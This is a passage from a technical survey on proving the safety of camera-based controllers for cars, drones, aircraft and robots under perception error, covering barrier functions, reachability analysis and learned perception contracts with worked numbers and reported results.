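Errors in speed can require a larger allowance than errors in position. If the car is travelling at 21 m/s when its instruments show 20, it needs 39.6 metres to stop, which is 3.6 metres more than the controller calculates. A bound on position error doesn't keep the speed error small. If two successive images are taken 0.1 seconds apart and each has a position error of up to 2 metres, the measured change in position can be wrong by 4 metres, and the speed computed from it by 40 m/s. Speed therefore needs its own sensor, or a filter over many images with its own error bound.

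Mitsch and colleagues also mention setting ε from a probability model, such as at two standard deviations. The theorem then applies only while the error stays within that bound. A normally distributed error exceeds two standard deviations in the dangerous direction in about 2.3% of measurements, or roughly once every four seconds at ten images a second.

### Allowing for missed frames

When the detector misses the obstacle, there is no d̂ to correct, and a controller that relies on the detector will keep driving as if the road were clear. Lengthening T is one way to allow for this. If the detector may miss the obstacle in five images in a row, 0.6 seconds can pass between two useful decisions instead of 0.1. A car that holds 20 m/s covers 10 metres in the extra half second, so the threshold rises by 10 metres. If the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the misses, the threshold rises from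 36.0 to 49.8 metres.

A tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects detected in earlier images, can bridge short gaps in detection without this drawback. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a stopped-car case in which the tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. The example assumes 40 km/h and ten images a second, so the approaching vehicle covers 10 metres during the nine misses and 5.6 metres during the five. At 20 m/s, it would cover 28 metres over the same 14 images. A permitted number of misses therefore means little without the speed, the frame rate and the distance at which the detector first found the obstacle.

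The nine misses are harmless only if the tracker reduces the stored distance as the vehicle advances. If it kept repeating the last reported distance, it would overstate the gap by 10 metres just before deleting the car from its records.

The safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, uses a template from *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021). For each dangerous driving scenario, the engineer works out which sequences of perception errors would cause a crash, then bounds how often they occur. Salay and colleagues warn that errors in successive images may share a cause. Rain may blur each image differently, but a car's poorly reflecting surface stays the same from one image to the next. If the detector misses a car in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴, but it can be close to 10% if the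 cause persists.

Salvi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by counting every miss as a crash. With a miss rate of 0.23 in the accepted conditions and a stopped car every 500 metres, they get a crash rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per image, or about one crash every three minutes. This bound is conservative, but too high to be useful for approving a car. A usable argument has to exclude the misses that the vehicle can survive, which requires justifying an assumption about how misses cluster.

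### VSRL: a proved filter behind an object detector

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding good outcomes, and some of the errors can be crashes. Hunt and colleagues wanted to prevent crashes during training when the controller works directly from images. Such a controller produces no state estimate, so their method, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), adds an object detector beside it:

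1. The detector extracts the positions of the safety-relevant objects from the image.
2. A monitor, derived from a proof in differential dynamic logic, tests whether the controller's chosen action is allowed at those positions.
3. If it isn't, the program replaces it with a random choice from the actions that are allowed.

The reward can still depend on anything in the image, so the detector does not need to recognise objects that don't matter for safety. Hunt and colleagues prove that every state is safe during training, and that if the learning algorithm converges to the best policy without the filter, it converges to the best safe policy with it. Both results rest on four assumptions:

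- The detector locates every object within ε of its true position, and the maximum number of objects is known.
- The machine starts in a safe state, and after any series of safe actions at least one safe action remains.
- The model of physical motion includes every movement that can occur.
- The model of the controller includes every action that can occur.

They compared VSRL with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in four simple environments. The figures are medians over at least four training runs:

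| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect X shapes, avoid O shapes | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow a leading vehicle | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up a room with obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last environment, hitting an obstacle creates more mess to clean up, so an unfiltered controller can earn more reward by behaving unsafely. VSRL ruled this out without changing the reward.

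Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". For a camera on a public road, most of the difficulty is in satisfying the first one. It must hold for every image the camera will ever take, and it requires detecting objects as well as locating them accurately, because a missed object has no reported position to compare with the true one. The assumption was easy to satisfy in these environments because the objects are simple drawings that always look the same, and Hunt and colleagues could train the detector on synthetic images made from one picture of each object and one background.

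If the detector locates both the vehicle and the obstacle to within ε, the errors can add up and make the distance between them wrong by 2ε, so the braking example in the same work allows each position an error of only ε/2. Changes in the error can also cause a problem. VSRL's proof applies the model of motion to the detected positions, so those positions must change as the model predicts. A detector whose error swings from +ε to −ε between images satisfies the first assumption, but it makes a stationary obstacle appear to jump by 2ε, which violates the third assumption unless the model allows for such jumps. The braking model above does not have this problem, because the true distance follows the laws of motion and each estimate only has to be close to it.

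### Control barrier functions

The braking rule permits or forbids a command for a whole cycle. A control barrier function instead limits the command at each instant, and the limit tightens gradually as danger approaches. The function β(s) is non-negative on the safe set. Its rate of change has one part λ(s) that does not depend on the command, and another part μ(s)·u that does. (Papers on the subject usually write h, L_f h and L_g h for β, λ and μ.) The ordinary condition is

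λ(s) + μ(s)·u + αβ(s) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, β may fall quickly. At the boundary, where β = 0, it may not fall at all, so the machine cannot leave the safe set. A small program takes the command that the main controller proposes and finds the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

For the car, take β = d − v²/2B and let the command u be the acceleration. Then λ = −v and μ = −v/B, and the condition becomes

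u ≤ −B + αBβ/v.

At 20 m/s, with B = 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the car may hold its speed at 53.3 metres, must brake at 4 m/s² at 40 metres, and must brake fully at 33.3 metres. This version assumes continuous control, so a real controller, which acts once per cycle, needs a further margin.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapt the condition to a controller that knows only the estimate ŝ. Earlier work on perception-based control had mostly studied linear systems, where the main concern is stability. Dean and colleagues use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a quantity can change with the state. If λ has the Lipschitz constant L₁ and the estimate is within ε of the true state, then λ(ŝ) differs from λ(s) by at most εL₁. With constants L₂ for αβ and L₃ for μ, it is enough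 that

λ(ŝ) + μ(ŝ)·u + αβ(ŝ) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ 0,

where ‖u‖ is the size of the command. It appears because an error in μ, the effect of the command, does more harm when the command is large. If only the car's distance is uncertain, λ and μ are exact and the correction reduces to αε. An error of 2 metres then lowers the permitted acceleration by αBε/v = 0.6 m/s², so at a reported 40 metres the car must brake at 4.6 m/s² instead of 4.

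The term ‖u‖ also changes the type of optimisation problem. In the ordinary condition u appears only linearly, so finding the nearest permitted command is a quadratic program. For a command with several components, ‖u‖ is √(u₁² + u₂² + …). Keeping this square root below a linear expression in u is called a second-order cone constraint, because the permitted commands form a slice through a cone. The set of permitted commands is still convex, with no holes or separate pieces, and standard solvers can find the nearest one while the machine runs.

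Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. If ‖μ(ŝ)‖ is greater than εL₃, a stronger command in the right direction increases safety by more than it increases the allowance for error, so a strong enough command always works if actuator limits are ignored. If ‖μ(ŝ)‖ is smaller, a stronger command doesn't help, and the condition can hold only if the machine's motion is safe enough without a command. Actuator limits can also make the condition impossible to satisfy. When the camera's estimate is 33.3 metres, the car's filter requires braking of 6.6 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 6. The condition can then no longer be used to prove that the car will avoid a crash, even though full braking from any state with β ≥ 0 still stops it in time.

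Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the program violate the condition at a high penalty. The program then always returns a command, but the safety guarantee no longer applies in full. Dean and colleagues note that a small slack has a limited effect. Anyone who relies on the proof should still record how often the slack is above zero, and by how much.

The same inequality can also be used as a specification. Solved for ε, it gives the largest error that the vision system may make in each true state:

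ε(s) < max{ ‖μ(s)‖/2L₃ , (λ(s) + αβ(s))/2(L₁ + L₂) }.

The factor of 2 appears because the condition must hold at every estimate the camera might produce in state s, and each estimate is itself uncertain by ε. The formula assumes no limit on the size of commands, so a machine with weak brakes needs a stricter version.

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that must not tip too far. When they shifted the measured pitch angle by a constant 0.2, the ordinary filter let the robot leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust one kept it inside. They then trained a vision model on 800 labelled images from a fixed virtual camera and assumed the same bound of 0.2. Again, only the robust filter kept the robot in the safe set, but the largest error in that run was 0.201, just above the bound, so the theorem did not strictly apply. They also estimated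 the Lipschitz constants by sampling points on a grid, which can miss the steepest point.

### Larger errors and indecision

*ATOM-CBF* (2025) points out that measurement-robust filters assume a fixed error bound, and proposes a filter that adapts to unfamiliar images. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) instead uses a robust barrier function, which replaces the Lipschitz terms with an adjustable safety term. The designer has to choose the term's gains, and very large gains make the commands fluctuate sharply in response to tiny changes in the state. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) reports the trade-off on a tracked robot with a depth camera, driving on a raised platform. Fixed gains made the robot brake early and stray further from its path. Gains that varied with the barrier function, but not with the changing uncertainty, made it unsafe.

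*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two types of filter. Point-based filters, including the measurement-robust and robust ones, evaluate the condition at the estimate and subtract a safety term. Set-based filters look for one command that is safe for every state the machine might be in. For example, if a drone flies towards a pole and its sideways position is uncertain, it should pass on the left in some of the possible states and on the right in others. A set-based filter may find no command that is safe in all of them, so the drone slows down or stops.

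To avoid this, Rober and colleagues propose a hybrid, the DMR filter. It uses the worst case over all possible states for λ + αβ, but evaluates μ, the effect of the command, only at the estimated state. After choosing a command, the program can check whether the remaining margin also covers the uncertainty in μ. If it does, the safety condition holds in the true state; otherwise, that step has no guarantee. In a second version, the NMR filter, a neural network learns the safety term, which makes the filter faster and less cautious but removes the guarantee.

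They simulated 1,000 flights of a drone past an obstacle at each noise level. The drone's model has 12 state variables:

| Filter | Collisions, noise 0.1 | Collisions, noise 0.3 | Goal not reached in time, noise 0.1 / 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% / 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust, low gain | 0% | 15.5% | 0% / 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust, high gain | 0% | 3.8% | 0% / 0% | 0.59 ms |
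| Robust, adaptive gain | 0% | 15.7% | 0% / 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Set-based (Duality) | 0% | 0% | 3.0% / 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.57 ms |

At the lower noise level, even the ordinary filter almost always worked, so a test with only small errors would have shown little difference between the methods. The comparison omits the measurement-robust filter of Dean and colleagues.

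Rober and colleagues also ran the NMR filter on a four-legged robot that estimated its position from its own movements. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. It collided in three of ten trials with the ordinary filter and in none with the NMR filter. The robot did not use a camera, but a drifting vision system would cause the same kind of error.

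### Reachability with bounded errors

The methods so far restrict what the controller may do. Reachability analysis can instead check whether any sequence of permitted errors would make a finished controller fail. RoVer-CoRe, the method in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, works backwards from the failure states. It treats the camera, the estimator and the controller as one system whose inputs are the perception error and any physical disturbance. For each state, it computes the smallest margin to failure the machine would have if an adversary chose these inputs at every moment. States with a positive margin are safe for the period analysed. The others form the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which some permitted sequence of inputs leads to failure.

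Standard Hamilton-Jacobi analysis looks for the best command in each state, which requires knowing the true state. RoVer-CoRe avoids this search because the controller is already fixed. For a simple controller, the program can find the worst error exactly. For a neural controller, a verification tool bounds the commands the network could give for any state estimate within the error bound, and the analysis assumes the worst command in that range. The result is more cautious but still safe to rely on.

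The first case study is a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Error bounds come from simulated test images, and a bound has coverage 0.99 if it contains 99% of the measured errors. The analysis proves that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds, or 100 metres of taxiing, for coverage up to 0.9968. The same controller fails the analysis at 0.997. The proof therefore leaves out about one test image in 310, and the errors in those images are large enough to affect the result. If such images turned up at random and the aircraft took one picture a second, about 6% of 20-second runs would include at least one. The proof does not cover those runs, although a single large error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway. Other controller settings passed at 0.997, so changing the controller can be an alternative to improving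 the camera.

In the second case study, a lunar rover estimates its position from images. While its headlights are off, the bound on its error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction and by 0.02 radians per second in heading. Turning on the lights resets the error to zero but uses energy. RoVer-CoRe uses the reachable tubes to compute how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and switches on the lights just in time. The lights came on slightly earlier for a neural controller than for the controller it imitated.

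Random testing was a poor substitute for this analysis because it missed many unsafe states, even with 10,000 simulated runs from each state. Random errors rarely combine in the worst way. The analysis also gave tighter bounds than NNV, a widely used verification tool that propagates sets of states step by step. In a simplified rover problem, NNV's tubes were 1.9 times as large after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds, because NNV overestimates the set of states at each step and the excess accumulates.

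The computing time and memory needed for Hamilton-Jacobi analysis grow quickly with the number of state variables. The taxiing analysis uses a grid of 101 points for each of three variables, or about a million points, and six variables would require about 10¹². Rober and colleagues left GUARDIAN, another filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, out of their drone comparison for this reason. The calculation is numerical, so its accuracy depends on the grid, and no theorem prover checks the result.

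### Planning a route that the camera can support

Perception errors are often larger in some places than in others, and a controller can take advantage of this by avoiding the bad places. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, plan the route and the corrections to it together:

1. A pretrained vision network turns each image into features, and a small learned network compresses these into a few numbers that should depend linearly on the state.
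2. From images with known true states, the program fits a curve that is meant to lie above the errors in those numbers. The curve gives a separate error bound for each state.
3. An optimiser chooses a planned route and a rule for correcting deviations from it. It computes how far past errors could push the machine off the route at each step, which gives a tube around the plan.
4. The optimiser moves each constraint inwards by the width of the tube. If the plan satisfies the tightened constraints, every run inside the tube satisfies the original ones.

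Because the tube's width depends on the route, the optimiser tends to select routes where the camera works well. In one test, a car had to cross a parking lot using an overhead camera whose view of the middle was almost completely blocked. VISION-SLS steered around the blocked area. A baseline that assumed perfect observations drove through it, and its uncertainty grew.

Each result comes from 15 starting states with 50 runs each. The other baseline sought out informative places but did not tighten the constraints:

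| Task | VISION-SLS: success / violations | Perfect observations assumed | No tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, overhead camera | 98.53% / 1.6% | 93.47% / 6.53% | 48.13% / 55.87% |
| Drone, onboard camera | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 29.47% / 92.8% |
| Humanoid robot, no camera | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 2% / 98% |

The humanoid has 59 state variables, far too many for a grid, but it measured its joint angles and body position directly, so this example shows only that the control method scales. Leeman and colleagues report three runs of a real wheeled robot with an onboard camera, all of which stayed within the computed tubes.

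Violations occurred in 12 of the 750 runs of the car task (1.6%). The theorem allows none if its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption failed in those runs, most likely the error bound. The fitting procedure may leave outliers above the curve. When Leeman and colleagues tested the bound at 500 random states, it held in 91.4% of them after calibration with 50 images and in 99% with 500 images. Using 1,500 images brought no further improvement. A route has 30 steps, so a bound that fails in 1% of states has several chances to fail along the way.

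### How much each method needs to know about the error

| Method | Required knowledge of the error | Main source of excess caution | Extent of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem in differential dynamic logic | A bound, which can stay a symbol until the end | Full error assumed at every decision | Unlimited time, for any controller that obeys the rule |
| Measurement-robust barrier function | A bound for each image, and Lipschitz constants | Worst cases of separate terms added together | Unlimited time, while a permitted command exists |
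| RoVer-CoRe | A bound for each variable, possibly changing with time | Adversarial errors; loose command bounds for neural controllers | One controller, for a fixed period, with few state variables |
| VISION-SLS | A bound for each state on the compressed observation | Outward rounding of model errors | One planned route and its corrections |

For a car braking in a straight line, the theorem adds almost no unnecessary margin, because the car needs every metre the rule requires if the camera does overestimate the distance by ε. Barrier functions become more conservative as the dynamics become more complicated, because a single Lipschitz constant must hold even at the steepest point in the safe set. RoVer-CoRe avoids this added conservatism, but its result applies to only one controller, so any change to the controller requires a new analysis.

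The form of the error bound can matter as much as the method. Suppose a camera overstates distances by up to 5%. A constant bound that covers distances up to 200 metres must be ε = 10 metres, which raises the car's threshold from 36.0 to 46.0 metres. If the proof can use the percentage directly, a reported distance of 37.8 metres is enough, because the true distance is then at least 36.0 metres.

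## Writing the requirement as a relation between true and estimated state

A percentage bound is a simple case of a perception contract, a relation M(s, ŝ) that defines which estimates ŝ are acceptable in each true state s. The acceptable error can vary along a lane and can be larger in one direction than in the other. M replaces the requirement R in both halves of the safety argument. The controller half must now show correctness, meaning that no allowed estimate leads the system out of the invariant I, and the perception half must show conformance, meaning that the real vision system produces only allowed estimates.

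A larger M makes conformance easier and correctness harder. If the vision system produces even one pair (s, ŝ) whose estimate leads the system out of I, no contract exists. The engineer then has to improve the network, change the controller or narrow the operating conditions.

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares a contract to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the limit never speeds. The speedometer's error bound is constant, but most of the benefit of contracts comes from bounds that change with the state.

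### How much error a lane allows

Take a car that has 0.85 metres of room on each side of its lane. Let y be its true offset from the centre and ŷ the reported offset. Suppose that at each step the controller moves the car sideways by a fifth of the reported offset, so the next offset is y − 0.2ŷ. (A real controller also needs the heading, which this example leaves out.) The car stays in its lane if |y − 0.2ŷ| ≤ 0.85, or equivalently

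|ŷ − 5y| ≤ 4.25.

This is the largest correct contract for this car and this invariant. In the centre of the lane, it allows any estimate between −4.25 and 4.25 metres. At the edge, where y = 0.85, it allows estimates from 0 to 8.5 metres, so the estimate may be too large but must not place the car on the wrong side of the centre. A constant error bound that is safe everywhere could be at most 0.85 metres, a fifth of the error this contract allows in the centre.

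The pattern depends on the invariant, though. Proofs about lane keeping often use a stricter condition, such as that the offset never grows, because a car that is inside its lane but heading outwards may be about to leave it. Under that condition, the tolerance shrinks to nothing in the centre, where any error moves the car slightly away from the line. The usual remedy is to let the offset grow while it is below a threshold, here 0.3 metres:

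| True offset y | Allowed ŷ if the car must stay in its lane | Allowed ŷ if the offset may never grow | Allowed ŷ if the offset may grow up to 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −4.25 to 4.25 m | exactly 0 | −1.5 to 1.5 m |
| 0.1 m | −3.75 to 4.75 m | 0 to 1 m | −1 to 2 m |
| 0.5 m | −1.75 to 6.75 m | 0 to 5 m | 0 to 5 m |
| 0.85 m | 0 to 8.5 m | 0 to 8.5 m | 0 to 8.5 m |

An invariant that is easy to prove with perfect perception can therefore be impossible to maintain with a camera, even when the car is in no danger.

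### Learning a contract from labelled images

With a realistic steering model, nobody can write the contract in one line. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) doubt that people could write useful contracts by hand, because doing so would require predicting a network's errors in every part of the lane. Their program, Perceptor, learns contracts instead. In one test case, a simulated electric car follows a lane 4 metres wide at about 2.8 m/s. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and other software converts them into an offset d and a heading error ψ.

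The invariant uses the Lyapunov function V = √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians. A Lyapunov function measures distance from the desired state and should fall as the system runs. At each step, V may not rise above the larger of its current value and a threshold ρ. The car starts within 1.2 metres of the centre and within 15° of the lane's direction, so V starts at 1.23 or less and, with ρ = 1, never exceeds 1.23. The car's reference point therefore stays within 1.23 metres of the centre, which leaves 0.77 metres for half the car's width.

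The program works as follows:

1. A simulator produces images from known positions and headings. For the car there were 24,144, showing roads with two, four and six lanes by day and at dawn. LaneNet's estimates turn each image into a pair (s, ŝ).
2. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, works out what the controller would do with each estimate. It labels the pair positive if the invariant survives and negative if it doesn't.
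3. The program divides the true states into 40 regions by offset and heading, and looks for a separate contract in each.
4. A learner builds a decision tree that separates the positive pairs from the negative ones without any mistakes. Each branch compares a sum or difference of the variables with a constant.
5. The solver looks for any pair, whether or not an image produced it, that the tree allows but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, it adds the pair to the data as a negative example, and the learner builds a new tree.
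6. When the solver finds no more counterexamples, the tree becomes the contract for that region.

Step 5 supplies the correctness proof, because the solver checks every possible pair, not only the recorded ones. The proof has a small gap because the solver approximates trigonometric functions and so sometimes returns pairs that the tree already excludes. When it returns only such false counterexamples, Perceptor accepts the contract, although Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

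One contract applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and pointing 0.10 to 0.16 radians back towards it. Written in terms of the error in offset e_d and the error in heading e_ψ, it comes to this:

- If e_d + e_ψ is below 0.163, then e_ψ must be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6°.
- If e_d + e_ψ is between 0.163 and 0.415, then y + 2θ − e_ψ must be at least 0.859, where y is the true offset to the left and θ the true heading.
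- If e_d + e_ψ is 0.415 or more, the contract forbids the estimate.

Positive errors make the car steer too far to the left, away from the centre. Every test limits errors in that direction only, so an estimate never violates the contract by making the car return to the centre too sharply. The middle condition allows larger errors only when the car is far from the centre, which matches the "may never grow" column in the table above.

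### Results for the car and a crop-row robot

The other test case is a farm robot that drives at 0.2 m/s between rows of maize 0.76 metres apart. Its network is a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition design, and was trained on 7,733 images from five fields and three growth stages. The robot must stay within 0.38 metres of the centre and within 30° of the row direction, because beyond that angle the camera faces the crops and the network fails.

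In the results below, "clean" regions are those in which every training image preserved the invariant, and "mixed" regions are those in which some did not. In a mixed region, the contract has to include only the harmless pairs. Some contracts could use only the errors, while others could use all four true and estimated values:

| System, invariant | Variables in the contract | Contracts found, clean regions | Contracts found, mixed regions | New pairs classified correctly, clean | New pairs classified correctly, mixed |
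|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, ρ = 0 | Errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Car, ρ = 0 | All four values | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 | 91.6% | 53.6% |
| Car, ρ = 1 | Errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 99.9% | 79.6% |
| Car, ρ = 1 | All four values | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| Robot, ρ = 1 | Errors | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Robot, ρ = 1 | All four values | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 | 100% | 99.5% |

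Relaxing the invariant helped most. It cut the number of mixed regions for the car from 18 to 10, and the program also found contracts faster. When the car's speed could be anything from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, contracts with all four values succeeded in all 40 regions. (The paper's text reports success in all 30 clean regions at constant speed too, but its tables give 26.)

The new images came from 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds and 400 robot runs of 10 seconds. Astorga and colleagues call the percentages "precision". They count a pair of true and estimated states as correct if the contract allows it and it is harmless, or if the contract forbids it and it breaks the invariant. Precision therefore differs from conformance, because a harmful estimate that the contract forbids raises the score but violates the contract. Since the solver has checked that the contracts allow no harmful pairs, nearly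 all the mistakes must be harmless estimates that a contract rejects. The high scores show that the contracts separate harmless pairs from harmful ones fairly accurately.

They do not show that the car is safe, and Astorga and colleagues say that it isn't. In the mixed regions, the training set already contains images that lead to a violation. When the car is near the edge and pointing outwards, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives off the road. No contract for the whole lane can satisfy both conditions with this network and controller.

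An earlier method, from Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, uses simpler shapes. It fits a straight-line relation between true and estimated values in each region, then finds the largest set around it that keeps the system safe. The result is easy to read. Astorga and colleagues compared their learned contracts with a later version of this method, from Hsieh, Li and colleagues in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. The later version took 5 seconds per region, compared with more than 90 for the contracts. However, in mixed regions its sets contained only 51% of the harmless training pairs on average, while the contracts contained practically all of them.

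### Narrowing the conditions until a contract exists

A contract may exist for some operating conditions even when none exists for all of them. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) search for a contract and its operating conditions together. Their algorithm, DaRePC, represents M(s) as a ball of estimates whose centre and radius depend on s. Because the centre can differ from s, a systematic bias moves the ball without enlarging it.

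1. The program samples true states and conditions, produces the images and runs the vision system on them. It fits the centre to the estimates, then chooses the radius so that the balls contain a required fraction of them, such as 91%.
2. It computes the reachable set with M in place of the camera and the network.
3. If the reachable set stays inside the safe region, the program returns the contract and the conditions.
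4. If the reachable set lies completely outside the safe region at some moment, it returns the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
5. If the reachable set lies partly outside, it splits the starting states into smaller sets, removes conditions in which the errors are large, and fits a new contract.

The contract has to hold in every state that the system can reach, but those states are known only after the proof. Li and colleagues therefore start from a large overestimate of the reachable states and fit the contract there. They can then use the contract to prove that the system stays within a much smaller set. They also prove that the search ends, provided that the system is clearly safe or clearly unsafe in one nominal condition and that the contracts converge to the vision system's actual behaviour as the range of conditions shrinks towards that nominal condition.

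DaRePC was applied to a simulated aircraft landing and to a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates. The aircraft starts about 120 metres up and descends at 3°. One network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and attitude. The drone uses a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions and keeps those that best match the camera's images.

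| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Estimated from images | Position, yaw, pitch | Position, yaw |
| Conditions searched | Ambient light 0.2 to 1.2, sun angle −0.1 to 0.6 radians | Fog 0 to 1, light −1 to 0 |
| Refinements needed | 12 | 23 |
| Required conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the fitting data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in new simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
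| Violations in accepted conditions | 0 of 30 flights | 0 of 20 flights |
| Violations in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 flights | 19 of 20 flights |

The light values are settings in the simulator, with 1.0 as the nominal level for landing. The algorithm rejected many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also rejected light levels near nominal, from 0.95 to 1.1, when the sun angle was between 0.25 and 0.4 radians, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles, it accepted light levels from 0.4 to 0.6, since the sun made up for the dim surroundings. Separate ranges for light and sun angle can't describe this domain, because they would have to include the glare or exclude dim conditions in which the system works. For the drone, the accepted conditions formed a simple region around clear air and full light.

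DaRePC returned a counterexample for the landing when the starting positions covered a wider range, including altitudes from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122. All 30 simulated flights from the states and conditions it identified violated the requirement.

The theorem assumes full conformance, which the contracts don't achieve. In the 30 landings in accepted conditions, 410 of about 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract (about 14 per landing), yet every landing met the requirement. The aircraft evidently tolerates some violations, but the proof doesn't cover any flight that contains one. The conformance figures on the fitting data are also weaker evidence than they look, because Li and colleagues use a statistical bound that assumes the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn, whereas DaRePC fits the contract to those same samples and removes difficult conditions in the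 process. The figures from new flights don't have this problem.

The error of the drone's particle filter depends on earlier images as well as the current state, so Li and colleagues took their samples along the planned route. A different route, especially one with sharper turns, would need a new contract.

### Contracts that guarantee convergence

A safety contract only keeps an aircraft inside permitted limits. A pilot would also want the aircraft to return to its planned path after a gust. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced Lyapunov perception contracts in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. These contracts keep the conformance condition but replace the correctness condition with a requirement that the Lyapunov function V decrease for every state outside a target region and every estimate that M allows. The system then moves towards the target region from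 any starting point covered by the contract.

The target has to be a region because a persistent camera error can hold an aircraft slightly off the path forever, as happened to the taxiing aircraft that settled 3 metres from the centreline. For landing, the target region is V ≤ 6.48. V includes half the squared position error, so this limit keeps the aircraft within 3.6 metres of the planned path.

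The accompanying algorithm, DaReLPC, fits a contract in the same way as DaRePC but checks it differently. It divides the states into small cells and uses CROWN, which bounds a function's outputs over a range of inputs, to compute an upper bound on V's rate of change in each cell. If this bound is negative in every cell outside the target region, the contract is correct. Otherwise, the algorithm narrows the conditions and tries again. This check doesn't follow trajectories, so the result has no time limit, whereas DaRePC proves safety only for one set of starting states and one approach.

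Li and colleagues tested the method on landing with two sources of images. In the simulator, they searched ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 and sun angles from −0.1 to 0.6 radians, as before. For Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare, they searched light levels from 0.6 to 1 and snow levels from 0 to 0.4. The algorithm found a contract and a set of stable conditions for both sources. These sets again had irregular shapes, so whether a light level was acceptable could depend on the sun angle or snow level.

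In this version, the vision system estimates only position, and gyroscopes measure the aircraft's attitude directly. That makes the contract easier to satisfy, but a complete proof needs an error bound for the gyroscopes too. As with DaRePC, the program ensures only that a chosen fraction of sampled images satisfy the contract, so the stability theorem holds for the real system only if the remaining images satisfy it too.

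### Deriving the requirement from the controller alone

All the contracts so far depend on images from a particular network. An engineer who has no network yet, or who expects to retrain it, can compute the requirement from the controller and the laws of motion. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* does this for the taxiing aircraft with limits of 8 metres and 35°:

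1. It divides the offset into intervals and the heading into three ranges, and models the controller and the aircraft as a machine with finitely many states.
2. It checks that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is right. This exposes faults that have nothing to do with perception.
3. It then lets the estimates take any value at every step and finds all sequences that can end in a violation.
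4. It removes those sequences. The ones that remain form the weakest assumption.

The assumption is the weakest in the sense that a perception system keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies the assumption. The assumption concerns sequences of estimates, so it can allow an error at one moment and forbid the same error at another. The algorithm can convert the assumption into slightly stricter rules that apply to single images and have the same form as a perception contract.

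One of these rules applies when the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres right of the centreline and pointing 11.7° to 35° further right. The rule allows the network to give the correct ranges for both offset and heading, the correct heading range with an offset near the centre, or the correct offset range with a nearly straight heading. It allows only these three answers because they make the controller turn left, and the other six possible answers don't.

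The computation remains practical with finer intervals. With 101 intervals for the offset, the model of controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, but the assumption had only 301 and took 82 seconds to compute. However, the model of motion is crude. In the version with three intervals, each step moves the aircraft sideways by one whole interval of about 5.3 metres or not at all. The "if and only if" holds for that model, and applying it to a real aircraft requires a proof that the model includes every movement the aircraft can make.

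A version of the assumption that mentions only estimated states can serve as a runtime monitor. It has to be stricter because it cannot compare the estimates with the true states. For two versions of the taxiing network, the probability of violating this stricter assumption at least once approached 1 as the run grew longer.

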